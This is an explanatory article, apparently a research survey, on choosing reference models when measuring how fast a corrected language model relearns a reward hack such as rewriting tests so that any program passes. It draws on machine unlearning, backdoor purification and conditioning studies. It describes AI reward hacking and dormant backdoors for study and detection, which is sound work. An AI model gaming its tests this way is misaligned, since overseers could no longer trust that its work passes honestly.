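# Baselines and Controls for Comparing How Fast Corrected and Untrained Models Relearn a Behaviour

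## Why relearning speed needs a comparison model

A reward hack is a way of scoring well on a training reward without doing the task as intended. In the usual example, a developer trains a model by rewarding every program it writes that passes a set of tests. The model can earn the reward by writing a correct program or by rewriting the tests so that any program passes. This kind of training, called reinforcement learning, strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, so once the model has found that it can rewrite the tests, further training makes it do so more often.

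Developers who notice this usually train the model further, penalising the hack, adding examples of honest solutions, or repairing the tests, until the hacking stops. The result is a corrected model, meaning one that learned the unwanted behaviour and then stopped showing it after further training. It is unclear what the correction did to the weights, the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. It could be removal, where the weights no longer hold anything specific to the hack, or suppression, where whatever produced the hack is still in the weights but something learned later blocks it. Both produce the same behaviour for as long as the block holds.

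One way to look for a difference is to train the corrected model on the hack again and measure how fast the hack returns. A quick return may be a sign of suppression, as many people assume, but it can only be judged quick relative to a comparison model. Depending on which comparison model is chosen, the same measurement can be strong evidence or almost none.

Most of what researchers know about this choice comes from outside reward hacking, including from machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model forget particular data, and from experiments that teach language models invented facts. A hack is a strategy, and a model may not store a strategy in its weights the way it stores a fact or a class of images, so the results below apply to hacks only by analogy.

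### The relearning test

The test itself is simple to run:

1. Choose the relearning data, meaning the examples or environments on which the model will practise the hack again. Set aside other tasks of the same kind for measuring.
2. Measure how often the corrected model hacks on the measuring tasks before any relearning. After a thorough correction this should be close to zero.
3. Train on the relearning data, pausing to measure after, say, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 updates. An update, or step, is one adjustment of the weights.
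4. Plot the hacking rate against the number of updates. The result is the relearning curve. If the rate sits at zero for a while, the probability that the model gives to a hacking answer makes a finer scale.
5. Fix a criterion, such as hacking on half of the measuring tasks, and count the updates needed to reach it.
6. Repeat everything, with the same data and settings, on a comparison model.

Almost all of the difficulty is in the last step.

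### Ebbinghaus's savings measure

The idea of measuring memory by relearning dates from 1885, when the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, in *Memory*, reported a long series of experiments on himself. He learned rows of 13 nonsense syllables until he could recite them twice without error, waited for anything from 20 minutes to 31 days, and then learned the same rows again to the same point. His measure was the share of the work that the earlier learning had spared him. Murre and Chessa (2023), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write it as

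savings = (L − Lₜ) / L = 1 − Lₜ / L

where L is the time the first learning took and Lₜ the time relearning took after a delay t. If a list took 25 repetitions at first and takes 20 a day later, to use the example that Murre and Dros (2015), in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve*, give, savings are 5/25, or 20%. Ebbinghaus saved about a third of the original work after one day and still about a fifth after a month.

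Relearning speed can reveal a trace of earlier learning even when a person recalls nothing. In another experiment, Ebbinghaus read rows of 16 syllables only 8 or 16 times, then learned them the next day. By then they were so unfamiliar that he knew they were the same rows only because he had planned it that way. Six new rows took him 1,270 seconds on average, compared with 1,167 seconds for six he had read 8 times and 1,078 for six he had read 16 times, savings of 8% and 15%. The hope is that the relearning test can reveal a similar trace in a corrected model whose hacking rate is zero.

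The 1,270 seconds are the time Ebbinghaus took to learn "a similar but entirely new series". He used this time as the reference because he had stopped reading the rows in question before he mastered them, so he had no first learning time for them. The inventor of the method therefore already worked with two references, the learner's own past and material the learner had never seen. Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, notes that references still vary across the literature, from a learner's earlier trajectory to models never exposed to the target.

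Comparing a learner with its own past is convenient, but L and Lₜ then come from a learner in two different conditions. Ebbinghaus already found that he learned more slowly late in the day, so he needed a correction to compare the times for rows he learned in the morning and relearned in the evening. Practice, in contrast, makes later learning faster, because people get better at learning nonsense syllables in general. Murre and Dros had their one subject work through 33 lists before the main experiment to get most of that improvement out of the way. A model that has been through corrective training is also in a different condition from when it first picked up the hack, and the difference is usually much larger than between Ebbinghaus's mornings and evenings.

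### One relearning time and three references

Suppose a model first took 200 steps to learn a hack. After correction it takes 80 steps to relearn it to the same criterion. Two other models get the same relearning data. One is a never-trained reference: a model as like the corrected one as possible, including the same corrective training, that never trained on the hack. It needs 90 steps. The other is a related-exposure control, which trained on the same kind of material, in the same format and on the same tasks, but without the hack. It needs 82. The figures are invented, and the arithmetic is short:

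- against the model's own past, savings are 1 − 80/200 = 60%;
- against the never-trained reference, 1 − 80/90 = 11%;
- against the related-exposure control, 1 − 80/82 = 2%.

The corrected model relearned the hack in 120 fewer steps than it first took, but a model that had never learned the hack also saved 110 steps against that same starting figure after the same corrective training. Someone who saw only the first result would probably conclude that the hack had remained in the weights. The corrective training may explain most of the saving. It ran on coding tasks, so it made both models better at coding, and it may have taught them where the test files are and how to edit them. If it penalised examples of the hack, it also exposed the second model to a hack it had never produced.

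The related-exposure control accounts for another 8 steps, which leaves 2 unexplained. Whether those 2 steps are meaningful depends on the seed noise floor, which is the difference in relearning speed between models that have the same history but different random seeds (the number that fixes the chance elements of training, such as the order of examples). If two such models often differ by 5 steps, a difference of 2 is not evidence of anything.

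A poor reference can also hide a trace. Suppose the correction damaged the model so that it learns everything more slowly, and it now needs 210 steps to relearn the hack. Compared with the 200 steps it first took to learn the hack, savings are −5%, which looks like thorough removal. If a never-trained reference with the same damage needs 300 steps, savings against that reference are 30%. Nobody can know in advance whether comparing the model with its own past will make the correction look better or worse than it is.

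### Three summaries of a relearning curve

So far we have summarized the whole curve with a single number, steps to criterion. Researchers also use two other numbers, and which of two models counts as relearning faster can depend on which of the three they use.

Steps to criterion is the number of updates a model needs to reach a fixed level of performance. It is easy to explain and the savings formula requires it, but it ignores the rest of the learning curve. In *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022) found that image classifiers regained most of their accuracy on a forgotten class within very few steps but took a very long time to recover fully. A criterion set at the original accuracy would have classed those models as slow relearners. Chundawat and colleagues therefore accept any accuracy within 5 to 10% of the original. They warn that every model passes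 at once if this margin is too wide, and that the results become unstable if it is too narrow. Memory researchers had the same problem when they used perfect recitation as the criterion, and Murre and Chessa mention lowering it to, for example, 80% or 50% correct.

Gain after a fixed number of steps is the level after, for example, 10 updates minus the level at the start. It can be calculated even for a model that never reaches the criterion, and it adjusts for a model that was already hacking a little at the start. But it can miss differences that appear only at other points in training. In Zhou's experiment, which taught invented facts to a small language model, the advantage of previously learned facts peaked at around 2 updates and had nearly vanished by 16. Because a single measurement at 16 would have shown almost no advantage, Zhou averages the gain over updates 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16.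 Gain also depends on the starting level, since a model that starts high has less room to rise.

Area under the curve adds up the level of the behaviour over the whole run, so it uses every measurement. It doesn't show when relearning happened, because a burst of early relearning and a steady later climb can give the same total. Unless the researcher subtracts the starting level, a higher start increases the area even if relearning is no faster. The area also depends on the spacing of the measurements, which is why Zhou avoids it, and on when the run ends.

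Two invented models illustrate the disagreement. Model A jumps from 0 to 60% hacking in 10 steps, then climbs evenly to 90% at step 150. Model B climbs evenly from 0 to 90% over 100 steps. Both then stay at 90%.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to 90% | 150 | 100 | B |
| Steps to 50% | about 8 | about 56 | A |
| Gain after 10 steps | 60 points | 9 points | A |
| Gain after 100 steps | 79 points | 90 points | B |
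| Area up to step 150 | 20% larger than B | | A |
| Area up to step 400 | 6% larger than B | | A, barely |

Of the two models, Model A looks more like one whose hacking was only suppressed, because most of the behaviour returns almost at once. But if we ranked the models by how many steps they take to reach a 90% criterion, Model A would rank as the better corrected.

The choice of criterion would not matter if memory strength grew in proportion to study time, as Murre and Chessa suppose. If it grows at rate ν, reaching the criterion in time L takes strength νL. After a delay, a fraction f of that strength is left, and relearning for time Lₜ has to supply the rest, so νL = νLf + νLₜ. Dividing by νL and rearranging gives (L − Lₜ)/L = f, so savings equal the fraction retained, whatever the criterion was. The assumption fits Ebbinghaus's own data very well, but it is a bad fit for relearning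 curves that rise steeply and then flatten, as those in Zhou's experiment do. For such curves, a saving of 60% does not mean three times as much retained behaviour as a saving of 20%. The safest practice is to choose the summary measure before seeing the curves and to publish the curves themselves.

### Relearning time in machine unlearning

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) introduced relearning time to machine unlearning in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, and they compared it with that of a reference model. They wanted to make image classifiers forget a class, or a hundred images from one, but worried that a network might still hold the information and only suppress it in the output. They therefore measured "re-learn time", the number of epochs (passes through the data) that a network needed on the forgotten images before its loss, a measure of error, fell to a fixed threshold.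 The reference model was a network trained from scratch without those images.

Comparing relearning speed with that of a network that had never seen the forgotten class changed the assessment of several methods. One method raised the network's error on that class to 100%, the same as in the comparison network, so judged by its outputs alone it had forgotten the class perfectly. But it relearned the class very quickly. Networks treated with Golatkar and colleagues' own methods, which add noise to the weights, took longer and came closer to the comparison network.

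Their results also show that a reference model shouldn't be expected to score zero. When they removed only a hundred images of a class, the network that had never seen those images still classified about 80 to 85% of them correctly, because it had learned the class from other images. Golatkar and colleagues note that some properties of forgotten data can always be inferred (a forgotten face probably had two eyes), so only the additional information in the weights matters. Similarly, a capable model may find a reward hack by itself as soon as the reward allows it, so some relearning speed comes from general capability.

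In *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning*, Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues (2021) proposed a method that first impairs a network with learned noise and a very high learning rate, then repairs its general performance. According to Chundawat and colleagues, the 2021 study also used relearn time to evaluate the result. About two months later, in January 2022, Chundawat and colleagues added a never-trained reference model to the measure. Their Anamnesis Index divides the unlearned model's relearning time by that of a model trained from scratch without the forgotten class. Savings against this reference are 1 minus the index. On one set of images, two unlearning methods scored 0.81 and 0.11, or savings of 19% and 89%.

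In some tests, the retrained model reached the target within a single epoch, and the index rose above 200. Chundawat and colleagues call these values anomalous and attribute them to the tiny denominator. Any savings figure has the same weakness when the reference learns almost instantly, and every model in the comparison might well learn a simple reward hack that fast.

A survey of the field, *Machine Unlearning* (2024), defines relearn time without a comparison model, as the number of epochs an unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the forgotten data. It treats a short time as a sign of retained information, but rates the measure as easy to understand and weak as an evaluation. *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) shows how much a comparison model can add. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained unlearned image classifiers further on only the data they were supposed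 to keep. Accuracy on the forgotten images rose from around 50% to nearly 100%, although the classifiers saw none of those images again. A classifier retrained without the forgotten images got the same further training and stayed at 50%. Without this comparison, one could argue that the extra training simply made the classifiers better at everything.

Researchers are still proposing new versions of the measure. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) propose one that accounts for changes in both weights and predictions.

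### The missing baseline

Golatkar and colleagues could train their reference model because their networks were small. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) make the lack of a reliable baseline for large language models their main objection to relearning time. Without one, they argue, the number of steps a model takes to recover information can't show whether unlearning hid the information or removed it. Retraining from scratch on filtered pretraining data would provide a baseline, but they consider that impractical at this scale. They add that some methods deliberately slow later fine-tuning, and for those methods even a long relearning time is poor evidence of removal. Instead of measuring speed, they test whether retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others.

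They also say exactly what removal would mean. Take a question with two plausible answers, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after training and U the unlearning process. Removal is complete if and only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. In words, the weights after unlearning would have looked no different, apart from chance, if the answer had been the other one. Deeb and Roger restrict this to facts that are practically impossible to guess, and reward hacks mostly fail that condition. A neighbouring definition from Golatkar and colleagues transfers better. On their account forgetting has succeeded when nobody can do better than chance at telling whether the weights came from a model that trained on the data or from one that did not. Put "the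 hack" for "the data", and the never-trained reference is part of what removal means.

A comparison model may be easier to make for a reward hack than for a fact learned in pretraining. If the hack appeared late, during reinforcement learning, the developer may have a copy of the model saved just before, and training forward from that copy takes far less compute than starting again. The developer still has to choose what to train it on. Each candidate below rules out a different way that relearning could be fast even if the hack did not survive correction, and a convincing test will usually need several.

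| Comparison model | What it shares with the corrected model | Rival explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same model at its first learning of the hack | Architecture and early training | The hack was always this quick to learn |
| Never-trained reference without the correction | All ordinary training, but neither the hack nor the correction | Ordinary training made the hack quicker to learn |
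| Never-trained reference with the same correction | Everything except training on the hack | The correction itself made the hack quicker to learn |
| Related-exposure control | The material, format and tasks of the hack training | Familiarity with the setting, without the hack, speeds up relearning |
| Capability-matched control | General ability and the level of damage from training | The corrected model learns everything faster, or the comparison model learns everything slower |
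| Corrected model with another random seed | The whole history, including the hack | The gap is chance variation between training runs |
| Models known to hide the hack or to lack it | The relearning data and settings | The test cannot tell hidden from absent in the first place |

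## Comparing with a model that never learned the behaviour

Comparing a corrected model with one that never learned the hack tests whether the correction removed the hack from the weights. If nothing specific to the hack remains, the corrected model has no head start and should learn the hack no faster than the other model. If it does learn faster, and the two models are otherwise alike, something from the first learning has survived.

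*From Dormant to Deleted* states the standard formally. Let U be the unlearned model and N a model trained from scratch without the forgotten examples. Fine-tune both in the same way, A, on the retained data R plus a few of the forgotten examples F, then measure accuracy on the rest of the forgotten examples. The unlearning resists relearning if

accuracy of A(U, R ∪ F) ≤ accuracy of A(N, R ∪ F)

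This standard is one-sided. A model that recovers less than N also passes, even if the only reason is that unlearning damaged it.

A model that never learned a behaviour can improve surprisingly quickly when put through a relearning procedure. Without testing such a model, a similar improvement in a corrected model could be mistaken for memory of the behaviour. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) describes a way to bring back a forgotten class of images without using any real images. The method freezes the whole classifier except its last layer and feeds that layer random points. It gives the forgotten class's label to the points the classifier is least sure about, then retrains the layer on those together with points it classified confidently. The paper also reports applying this method to classifiers that had never seen the class, using CIFAR-100, a collection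 of small photographs in 100 classes. Their accuracy on that class rose from zero to 47% on average, and to 80% for the easiest class.

Dehghani and colleagues therefore score each model and subtract the score of a classifier that never saw the forgotten class. The score is the harmonic mean of how much of the forgotten class the model recovered and how much accuracy it kept on the other classes. On CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes, average accuracy on the forgotten class recovered to 96% after an unlearning method called Bad Teacher. After another called SCRUB, it recovered to 33%, the same as in the never-trained classifiers. On a third collection, one method scored as high as 0.62 but exceeded its never-trained reference by at most 0.02. Dehghani and colleagues do not count a high score as evidence of residue when the excess is this small. They also report the largest excess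 among ten classes, which will often be slightly above zero by chance.

They match the reference class by class, which is necessary because the never-trained classifiers on CIFAR-100 recovered from 26% to 80%, depending on the class. Similarly, a never-trained reference for one reward hack probably can't be used for another.

### Same outputs, different weights

A model can behave almost exactly like one that never learned a behaviour and still pick up that behaviour much faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in two settings in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. In each setting, they trained a full model with both a wanted and an unwanted ability, and a reference model, which they call the oracle, that never learned the unwanted ability.

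In the language setting, the unwanted ability was Korean, and both models had 100 million parameters. The full model trained on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English and a billion of Korean, while the reference trained only on the English. In the arithmetic setting, the unwanted ability was multiplication and division, and both models had 300 million parameters. The full model trained for 1,000 steps on English text mixed with problems in all four operations, written as equations or short stories. The reference also trained for 1,000 steps, but with extra English text in place of the multiplication and division problems.

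Lee and colleagues then gave the full model an idealised correction. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. They trained the full model to reproduce the probabilities that the reference assigned, by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the reference's probability for a token, q is the full model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero only when the two agree completely. Because the training material included Korean in one setting and multiplication and division in the other, the full model learned to be as bad at these as a model that had never studied them. The divergence fell almost to zero. No developer could correct a real model this way, since anyone who has the never-trained model can simply use it.

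They put a second student through the same training, with the same architecture and the same outputs on the same texts, but started it from random weights.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained all three models on the unwanted material for 500 steps and measured progress every five steps. This came to about 8 million tokens of Korean in one setting and about 2 million tokens of mixed arithmetic and English in the other. The former full model picked up the unwanted ability quickly. The student that had started from random weights took about as long as the reference, and both were much slower than the former full model. They found the same ordering at each of ten learning rates, and also when they took the most successful rate at each step.

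Before relearning, no behavioural test on this material could have distinguished the three models, and during relearning they received the same data. The two students had also shared a teacher and a set of texts, so they differed only in the weights they started from. Whatever made the former full model faster must have been in those weights without showing in its outputs.

This design also addresses two rival explanations that apply to most relearning tests. The first is that the models may start from different levels of performance. Ordinary unlearning often leaves a model far from where a never-trained one would be. For example, a method that Lee and colleagues tested elsewhere in the study, which trains the model to do badly on Korean, raised its loss on Korean text from about 3.5 to over 30. Here all three models started at the same level. The second explanation is exposure to Korean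 during the correction. Both students processed Korean text while learning to imitate the reference, so if that alone had made Korean quick to learn, the student that started from random weights would also have learned it quickly.

The starting weights carried more than knowledge of Korean, though, because the former full model had gone through a complete pretraining before it began to imitate the reference, and the other student had not. A model with more training may learn any new language faster. But extra training is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because the slow student had trained on twice as much text as the reference, counting both languages, and was hardly any faster. A cleaner test would add a model that had trained on two billion tokens of English before imitating the reference.

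A further experiment by Lee and colleagues makes the weights look even more like the cause. They started from a model that they had trained to give uninformative answers on the unwanted material, and partly destroyed its weights:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

They then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged version until it had regained 95% of its performance on the wanted material or had gone through the pretraining data once. If the old weights make relearning fast, destroying more of them should slow it down, and it did. In the language setting, resistance to relearning grew roughly in line with α and was already noticeable at α = 0.2. In arithmetic, it became noticeable only at values of about 0.55 and above.

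It is less clear how large the effect would be for a reward hack. Korean made up half of the full model's training data, whereas a model may pick up a hack over a few hundred updates late in training. Those updates probably change the weights much less, so the gap to the reference could be small too.

### Forgotten digits, forgotten faces and backdoors

Real corrections give a less clean pattern. In *UNO*, Mandal and Gottwald (2025) tested several unlearning methods, including two of their own, on networks that generate images. One network, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, had to forget the digit 1. Another, trained on the CelebA collection of faces, had to forget male faces. Mandal and Gottwald then trained each unlearned network for 50 steps on 20 of the forgotten images, had it generate 128 images, and used a classifier to measure what share belonged to the forgotten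 class. They divided the change in this share by the change for a network that had previously trained only on the other images. A ratio of 1 means that the share changed equally in both networks.

On faces, all four methods gave ratios above 1, from 1.33 to 1.53. The networks relearned the forgotten faces faster than a network that had never drawn them could learn them, which suggests that traces remained. On digits, the ratios were far below 1, with the two new methods scoring 0.27 and 0.29.

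A network with no trace of the digit 1 should score about 1, like the network that never saw the digit. The digit result is 0.27, which is further below 1 than the results on faces are above it. Either the unlearning left behind a specific obstacle to drawing the digit, or it made the network a slower learner. Mandal and Gottwald instead take the result as a sign that the unlearning succeeded.

In the same experiment, gradient ascent, which reverses training on the forgotten images, ruined the network. It scored 0.000, the best possible resistance to relearning, but on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, it scored 612, compared with 21 for the original network. The new methods left image quality almost unchanged, at about 22, so such damage can't explain their low relearning scores, although a network could still produce good images but learn slowly. Each ratio comes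 from a single run. With 128 images, a share near one half has a standard error of more than 4 percentage points, so the small differences between methods mean little. The contrast between digits and faces is less likely to be due to chance, because every method shows it.

Backdoors are closer to reward hacks, because a backdoor is a behaviour rather than knowledge of a subject. An attacker adds altered images to the training data, each with a hidden pattern (the trigger) and, in most attacks, a false label. The trained classifier then works normally except on images containing the trigger, which it gives the label the attacker chose. Defenders "purify" such a classifier by pruning it or training it further, usually without knowing the trigger.

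Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily the backdoor comes back by comparing purified classifiers with two others. One was a clean classifier, which had never trained on a triggered image. The other was a backdoored classifier that they had purified "exactly", by fine-tuning it on images with the real trigger and the correct labels. In all of these classifiers, the trigger produced the attacker's label less than 6% of the time. Min and colleagues then trained each classifier for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten carried the trigger and the attacker's label. The table gives the percentage of triggered images on which the backdoor worked afterwards, for one network architecture on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs.

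| Classifier | Patch in the corner | Noise blended in | Image-specific pattern | Trigger without false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Exactly purified | 1.1 | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Purified by five usual methods, lowest to highest | 100 | 55–100 | 69–94 | 90–100 |
| Triggered images used for relearning | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Training on a handful of examples undid most or all of the purification achieved by the usual methods, but barely changed the clean classifier. A gap this wide is strong evidence that some of the backdoor had survived purification.

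The exactly purified classifiers had learned the backdoor as thoroughly as the others, but after correction they relearned it about as slowly as the clean classifier. So a correction can reduce a model's relearning speed to that of a model that never learned the behaviour. When a corrected model still relearns faster than that, having once learned the behaviour is not enough to explain the difference.

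The width of the gap depends partly on the number of triggered images. Min and colleagues deliberately kept this number low because more images, such as ten with the corner patch, would have taught the backdoor to the clean classifier as well. An arbitrary trigger makes such a choice possible. With a reward hack that makes obvious sense to a capable model, any number of examples that is enough for the corrected model to relearn the behaviour may also be enough for the reference model to learn it.

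### Three kinds of never-trained reference

For a model trained from scratch, the reference is simple to define. *Not Every Subject Should Stay* (2026), which studies software that judges from video how engaged a person is, gives a typical recipe. To judge whether a network has forgotten certain people, it is compared with a second network trained with the same architecture, preprocessing, optimisation and training protocol, on the same data except for the clips of those people. The first network should come close to the second. Doing badly on the forgotten people isn't enough, because an update can spoil those predictions without bringing the network any closer to one that never saw them.

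A reward hack usually appears in the middle of a long training process, so the developer must choose an earlier checkpoint, a sibling or a corrected sibling as the baseline.

An earlier checkpoint is a copy of the model saved before the hack appeared. If the developer kept one, it needs no extra training. But it missed the ordinary training that followed. If the model became a better programmer in the meantime, the checkpoint may be slower to learn the hack for that reason alone, and the corrected model will seem to have kept more of the hack than it did. It is also hard to know whether a checkpoint is early enough, since the probability of a hack can rise well before any hack shows up in a sample of answers.

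A sibling starts from that checkpoint and goes through the same ordinary training with the hack left out. If the hack is rewriting tests, the developer could use the same programming tasks with the test files locked. The developer also has to choose what, if anything, replaces the omitted training. Lee and colleagues did not replace the Korean text, so their reference trained on half as much text as the full model. For arithmetic, they substituted English text, which kept the number of steps equal but gave the reference extra practice in English. Locking the test files keeps both the tasks and the number of steps the same, although the sibling will still learn from different attempts than a model that hacks.

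A corrected sibling also goes through the corrective training. If the correction penalises the model whenever it hacks, a sibling that never hacks never receives the penalty, so the same procedure trains the two models quite differently. The developer can solve this by recording the examples used to correct the hacking model and training the sibling on them, so that the sibling sees hacks only as behaviour to avoid.

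### The two-by-two design

The choice between the sibling and the corrected sibling matters because a corrected model has had two things done to it. It learned the hack, and then it received the correction. Each can change how fast it learns the hack now. To separate them, vary one at a time, which gives four models. Suppose they need the following numbers of steps to reach the same criterion:

| | No correction | Correction |
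|---|---|---|
| Hack never taught | Untouched sibling: 200 steps | Corrected sibling: 260 steps |
| Hack taught | Original hacking model: already there | Corrected model: 220 steps |

The figures are invented. Against the untouched sibling, savings are 1 − 220/200 = −10%. The corrected model relearns the hack more slowly than a model that never had it, so the correction seems to have removed the hack entirely. Against the corrected sibling, savings are 1 − 220/260 = 15%. The model that had once learned the hack is faster than the one that went through the same correction without ever having learned it.

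The two results are consistent, as becomes clear when the comparison with the untouched sibling is split into two factors:

220/200 = (260/200) × (220/260)

1.10 = 1.30 × 0.85

The factor 1.30 means that a model with nothing to correct needs 30% more steps after the correction, perhaps because the correction damaged it or taught it to avoid editing test files. The factor 0.85 is the effect of having learned the hack, among models that received the correction. Comparing the corrected model with the untouched sibling multiplies the two factors, and here the slowdown from the correction hides the trace of the hack. Conversely, if the correction had made the models better at finding the test files, the untouched sibling would have been too slow a reference, and the comparison would have shown a trace where there was none.

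Both comparisons are useful. A developer who wants to know whether the corrected model is more likely to pick up the hack in later training than a model that never had it should use the untouched sibling, and might accept a result of −10%. The corrected sibling is the right reference for finding out whether any of the hack is left. That may matter in practice too, because a slowdown could wear off with further ordinary training while the trace of the hack remains.

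The original hacking model has no relearning time, since it meets the criterion before relearning starts. It still belongs in the design because it shows that the first training taught the hack and that the criterion can be met.

Even with the comparison split this way, the correction may have affected the two models differently. Only the hacking model had a habit to correct, so the correction may have changed its weights more and damaged it more. In that case, 15% understates the trace. The gap between 220 and 260 combines the trace with any such difference, and only a separate check of how well each model learns other things can distinguish the two.

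Most of the evidence so far lacks a corrected sibling, a model that never learned the behaviour but went through the same correction. Dehghani and colleagues, Mandal and Gottwald, and Min and colleagues all use references that never went through the unlearning or purification under test. This hardly matters for the backdoors, because purification alone is very unlikely to take a clean classifier from about 1% to 100%. It matters a great deal for the digits, because a network that had never seen a 1 might also have scored 0.27 after the same unlearning. The low score would then reflect only the effect of the unlearning. Lee and colleagues come closest to the full design, since their student from random weights received the correction without ever having had the ability. But that student also lacked the wanted abilities when the correction began, so it isn't quite a corrected sibling.

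### Objections to the never-trained reference

The most common objection is cost. Mandal and Gottwald also tested their methods on a generator with 675 million parameters, but did not report a relearning comparison for it because training a second one from scratch would have been too expensive. Starting from a checkpoint makes a sibling much cheaper, but one is not enough. With three seeds for each of the three models that have a relearning time, the developer needs nine trained models before the relearning runs begin.

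Using a thoroughly corrected model in place of one that never learned the reward hack would save money, but it would assume that thorough correction removes the hack, which is in doubt. Min and colleagues made a similar substitution in another experiment, using the exactly purified classifier in place of a clean one because a clean one may not be available in practice. They could justify this because they had already compared the two, but nobody has made that comparison for a reward hack.

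Even with a large budget, it isn't always possible to equalise the amount of training. The corrected model used updates both to learn the hack and to unlearn it. A sibling that skips the first stage gets fewer updates, and training it on something else to make up the difference teaches it something the corrected model didn't learn. Extra training can make a model learn related things faster, or make it learn more slowly, so the direction of the error is hard to predict. One way to check whether this matters is to train two siblings, one with the extra updates and one without. If they learn the hack at the same speed, the imbalance is probably harmless.

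The most fundamental objection is that no large language model is completely free of exposure to reward hacking. Its pretraining text probably includes discussions of programmers who tamper with tests and of AI systems that cheat on their rewards. *From Dormant to Deleted* uses small image classifiers partly to avoid this problem. The forgotten material is a definite list of images, so it is clear whether a model was trained on them. It is hard to identify which training examples gave a model a piece of knowledge or an ability, and a language model can infer things that nobody taught it directly.

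For a reward hack, "never trained" can only mean never trained on this hack. The corrected model and its sibling share the same pretraining, so whatever they learned about cheating from it affects both relearning times, and the difference between them comes from the later training. The comparison can therefore show whether the correction undid what reinforcement learning added, but not that the model is free of the hack, because the sibling may not be free of it either.

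Shared knowledge also limits what the test can detect. In the image experiments of *From Dormant to Deleted*, the unlearned classifiers and the retrained one behaved much alike when the forgotten images were typical of their class, and differed sharply only when the images were unusual. A classifier will recognise a typical photograph of an aeroplane even if it was never trained on that photograph. Some reward hacks are probably just as easy to guess, and the sibling will learn them almost as fast as the corrected model whether or not the correction removed anything. A hack that exploits an odd quirk of one particular grading program should give a much clearer result, because the sibling is unlikely to guess it.

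## Comparing with a model trained on related harmless material

A reference model that was never trained on the hack lacks the skills that support it as well as the hack itself. For example, a sibling model that trained with the test files locked never practised finding those files, reading their format or writing lines that the grader accepts. It has to learn these skills along with the hack, so it could easily learn more slowly than the corrected model even if the correction had removed the hack completely.

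A related-exposure control is trained on similar vocabulary, formats and tasks, but not on the behaviour itself. If the corrected model also relearns the behaviour faster than this control learns it, unfamiliarity with that material can't explain the difference. Zhou treats separating the effects of familiarity from those of having learned the behaviour before as a condition for interpreting savings (faster relearning) at all.

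### Re-paired words

Ebbinghaus's "entirely new" rows had the same weakness as a never-trained reference. He may have relearned his old rows faster partly because he had recently read their syllables, even if he remembered nothing about their order.

In 1971 the psychologist Thomas Nelson found a way around this. *A comparison of recognition and savings as retrieval measures* (Groninger and Groninger, 1980) describes and uses his method. People learn pairs of a number and a noun, such as 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR. Weeks later they see each number and try to recall its noun. The experimenter takes the pairs they miss, keeps about half of them unchanged, and shuffles the numbers and nouns of the rest, so that 44–BOOK and 96–CHAIR become 96–BOOK and 44–CHAIR. Everyone then studies the list once more. The old and new pairs contain equally familiar numbers and nouns, and differ only in which number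 goes with which noun.

Groninger and Groninger tested 35 students after two to four weeks. Some pairs seemed entirely forgotten, because the students could neither recall the noun nor match it to its number on a sheet. After one more look, they recalled 38% of these pairs when the pair was old and 25% when it was new. For pairs they had failed to recall but could still match, the figures were 60% and 27%. Nelson had already found savings for unrecognised pairs in 1978. Zhou cites that study and Colin MacLeod's 1988 study of pictures and words as precedents for comparing original with alternative associations.

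Re-pairing has a drawback, though. If a trace of 44–BOOK survives, it may help a student relearn that pair and also interfere with learning 96–BOOK. The difference of 13 percentage points would then include both effects. Groninger and Groninger guarded against the obvious form of this interference by never mixing remembered pairs with forgotten ones, but they couldn't rule out interference from traces too weak for their tests to detect. Zhou's experiment has the same problem.

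### Animals that had learned something else

Conditioning experiments are closer to the case of a corrected model, because in both, further training stops the behaviour. An animal first learns to respond to a signal, such as a tone, that comes just before an unpleasant stimulus. In extinction, the experimenter presents the signal alone until the animal stops responding. The experimenter then pairs the signal with the stimulus again.

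Macrae and Kehoe (1999), in *Savings after extinction in conditioning of the rabbit's nictitating membrane response*, compared three groups of rabbits that learned to close the third eyelid in response to a signal. One group relearned its original signal after extinction. Another had the same training and extinction but then learned a signal for a different sense, for example a light after a tone. The last group had no earlier training. Both pretrained groups learned much faster than the untrained one. Comparing only the first group with the untrained rabbits therefore could not have shown that its speed came from memory of the original signal, because rabbits with the same history also learned a new signal quickly.

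Kehoe and Holt (1984), in *Transfer across CS-US intervals and sensory modalities in classical conditioning*, used a control similar to training a model on related harmless material. Their experimental rabbits were trained with a gap of 400 milliseconds between the signal and the stimulus, and learned well. The control rabbits experienced the same kinds of events in the same setting, but with a gap of 2,800 milliseconds, which is too long for much learning.

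In *Behavioral and immunohistochemical characterization of rapid reconditioning following extinction of contextual fear*, Lattal used four groups of rats to separate the general and specific parts of relearning speed. Two groups received shocks, one in cage A and the other in cage B, and then spent time in the same cage without shocks until they no longer froze in fear. Two more groups spent as much time in cage A or cage B but received no shocks. All the rats then got a single shock in cage A, and Lattal measured how much they froze there afterwards.

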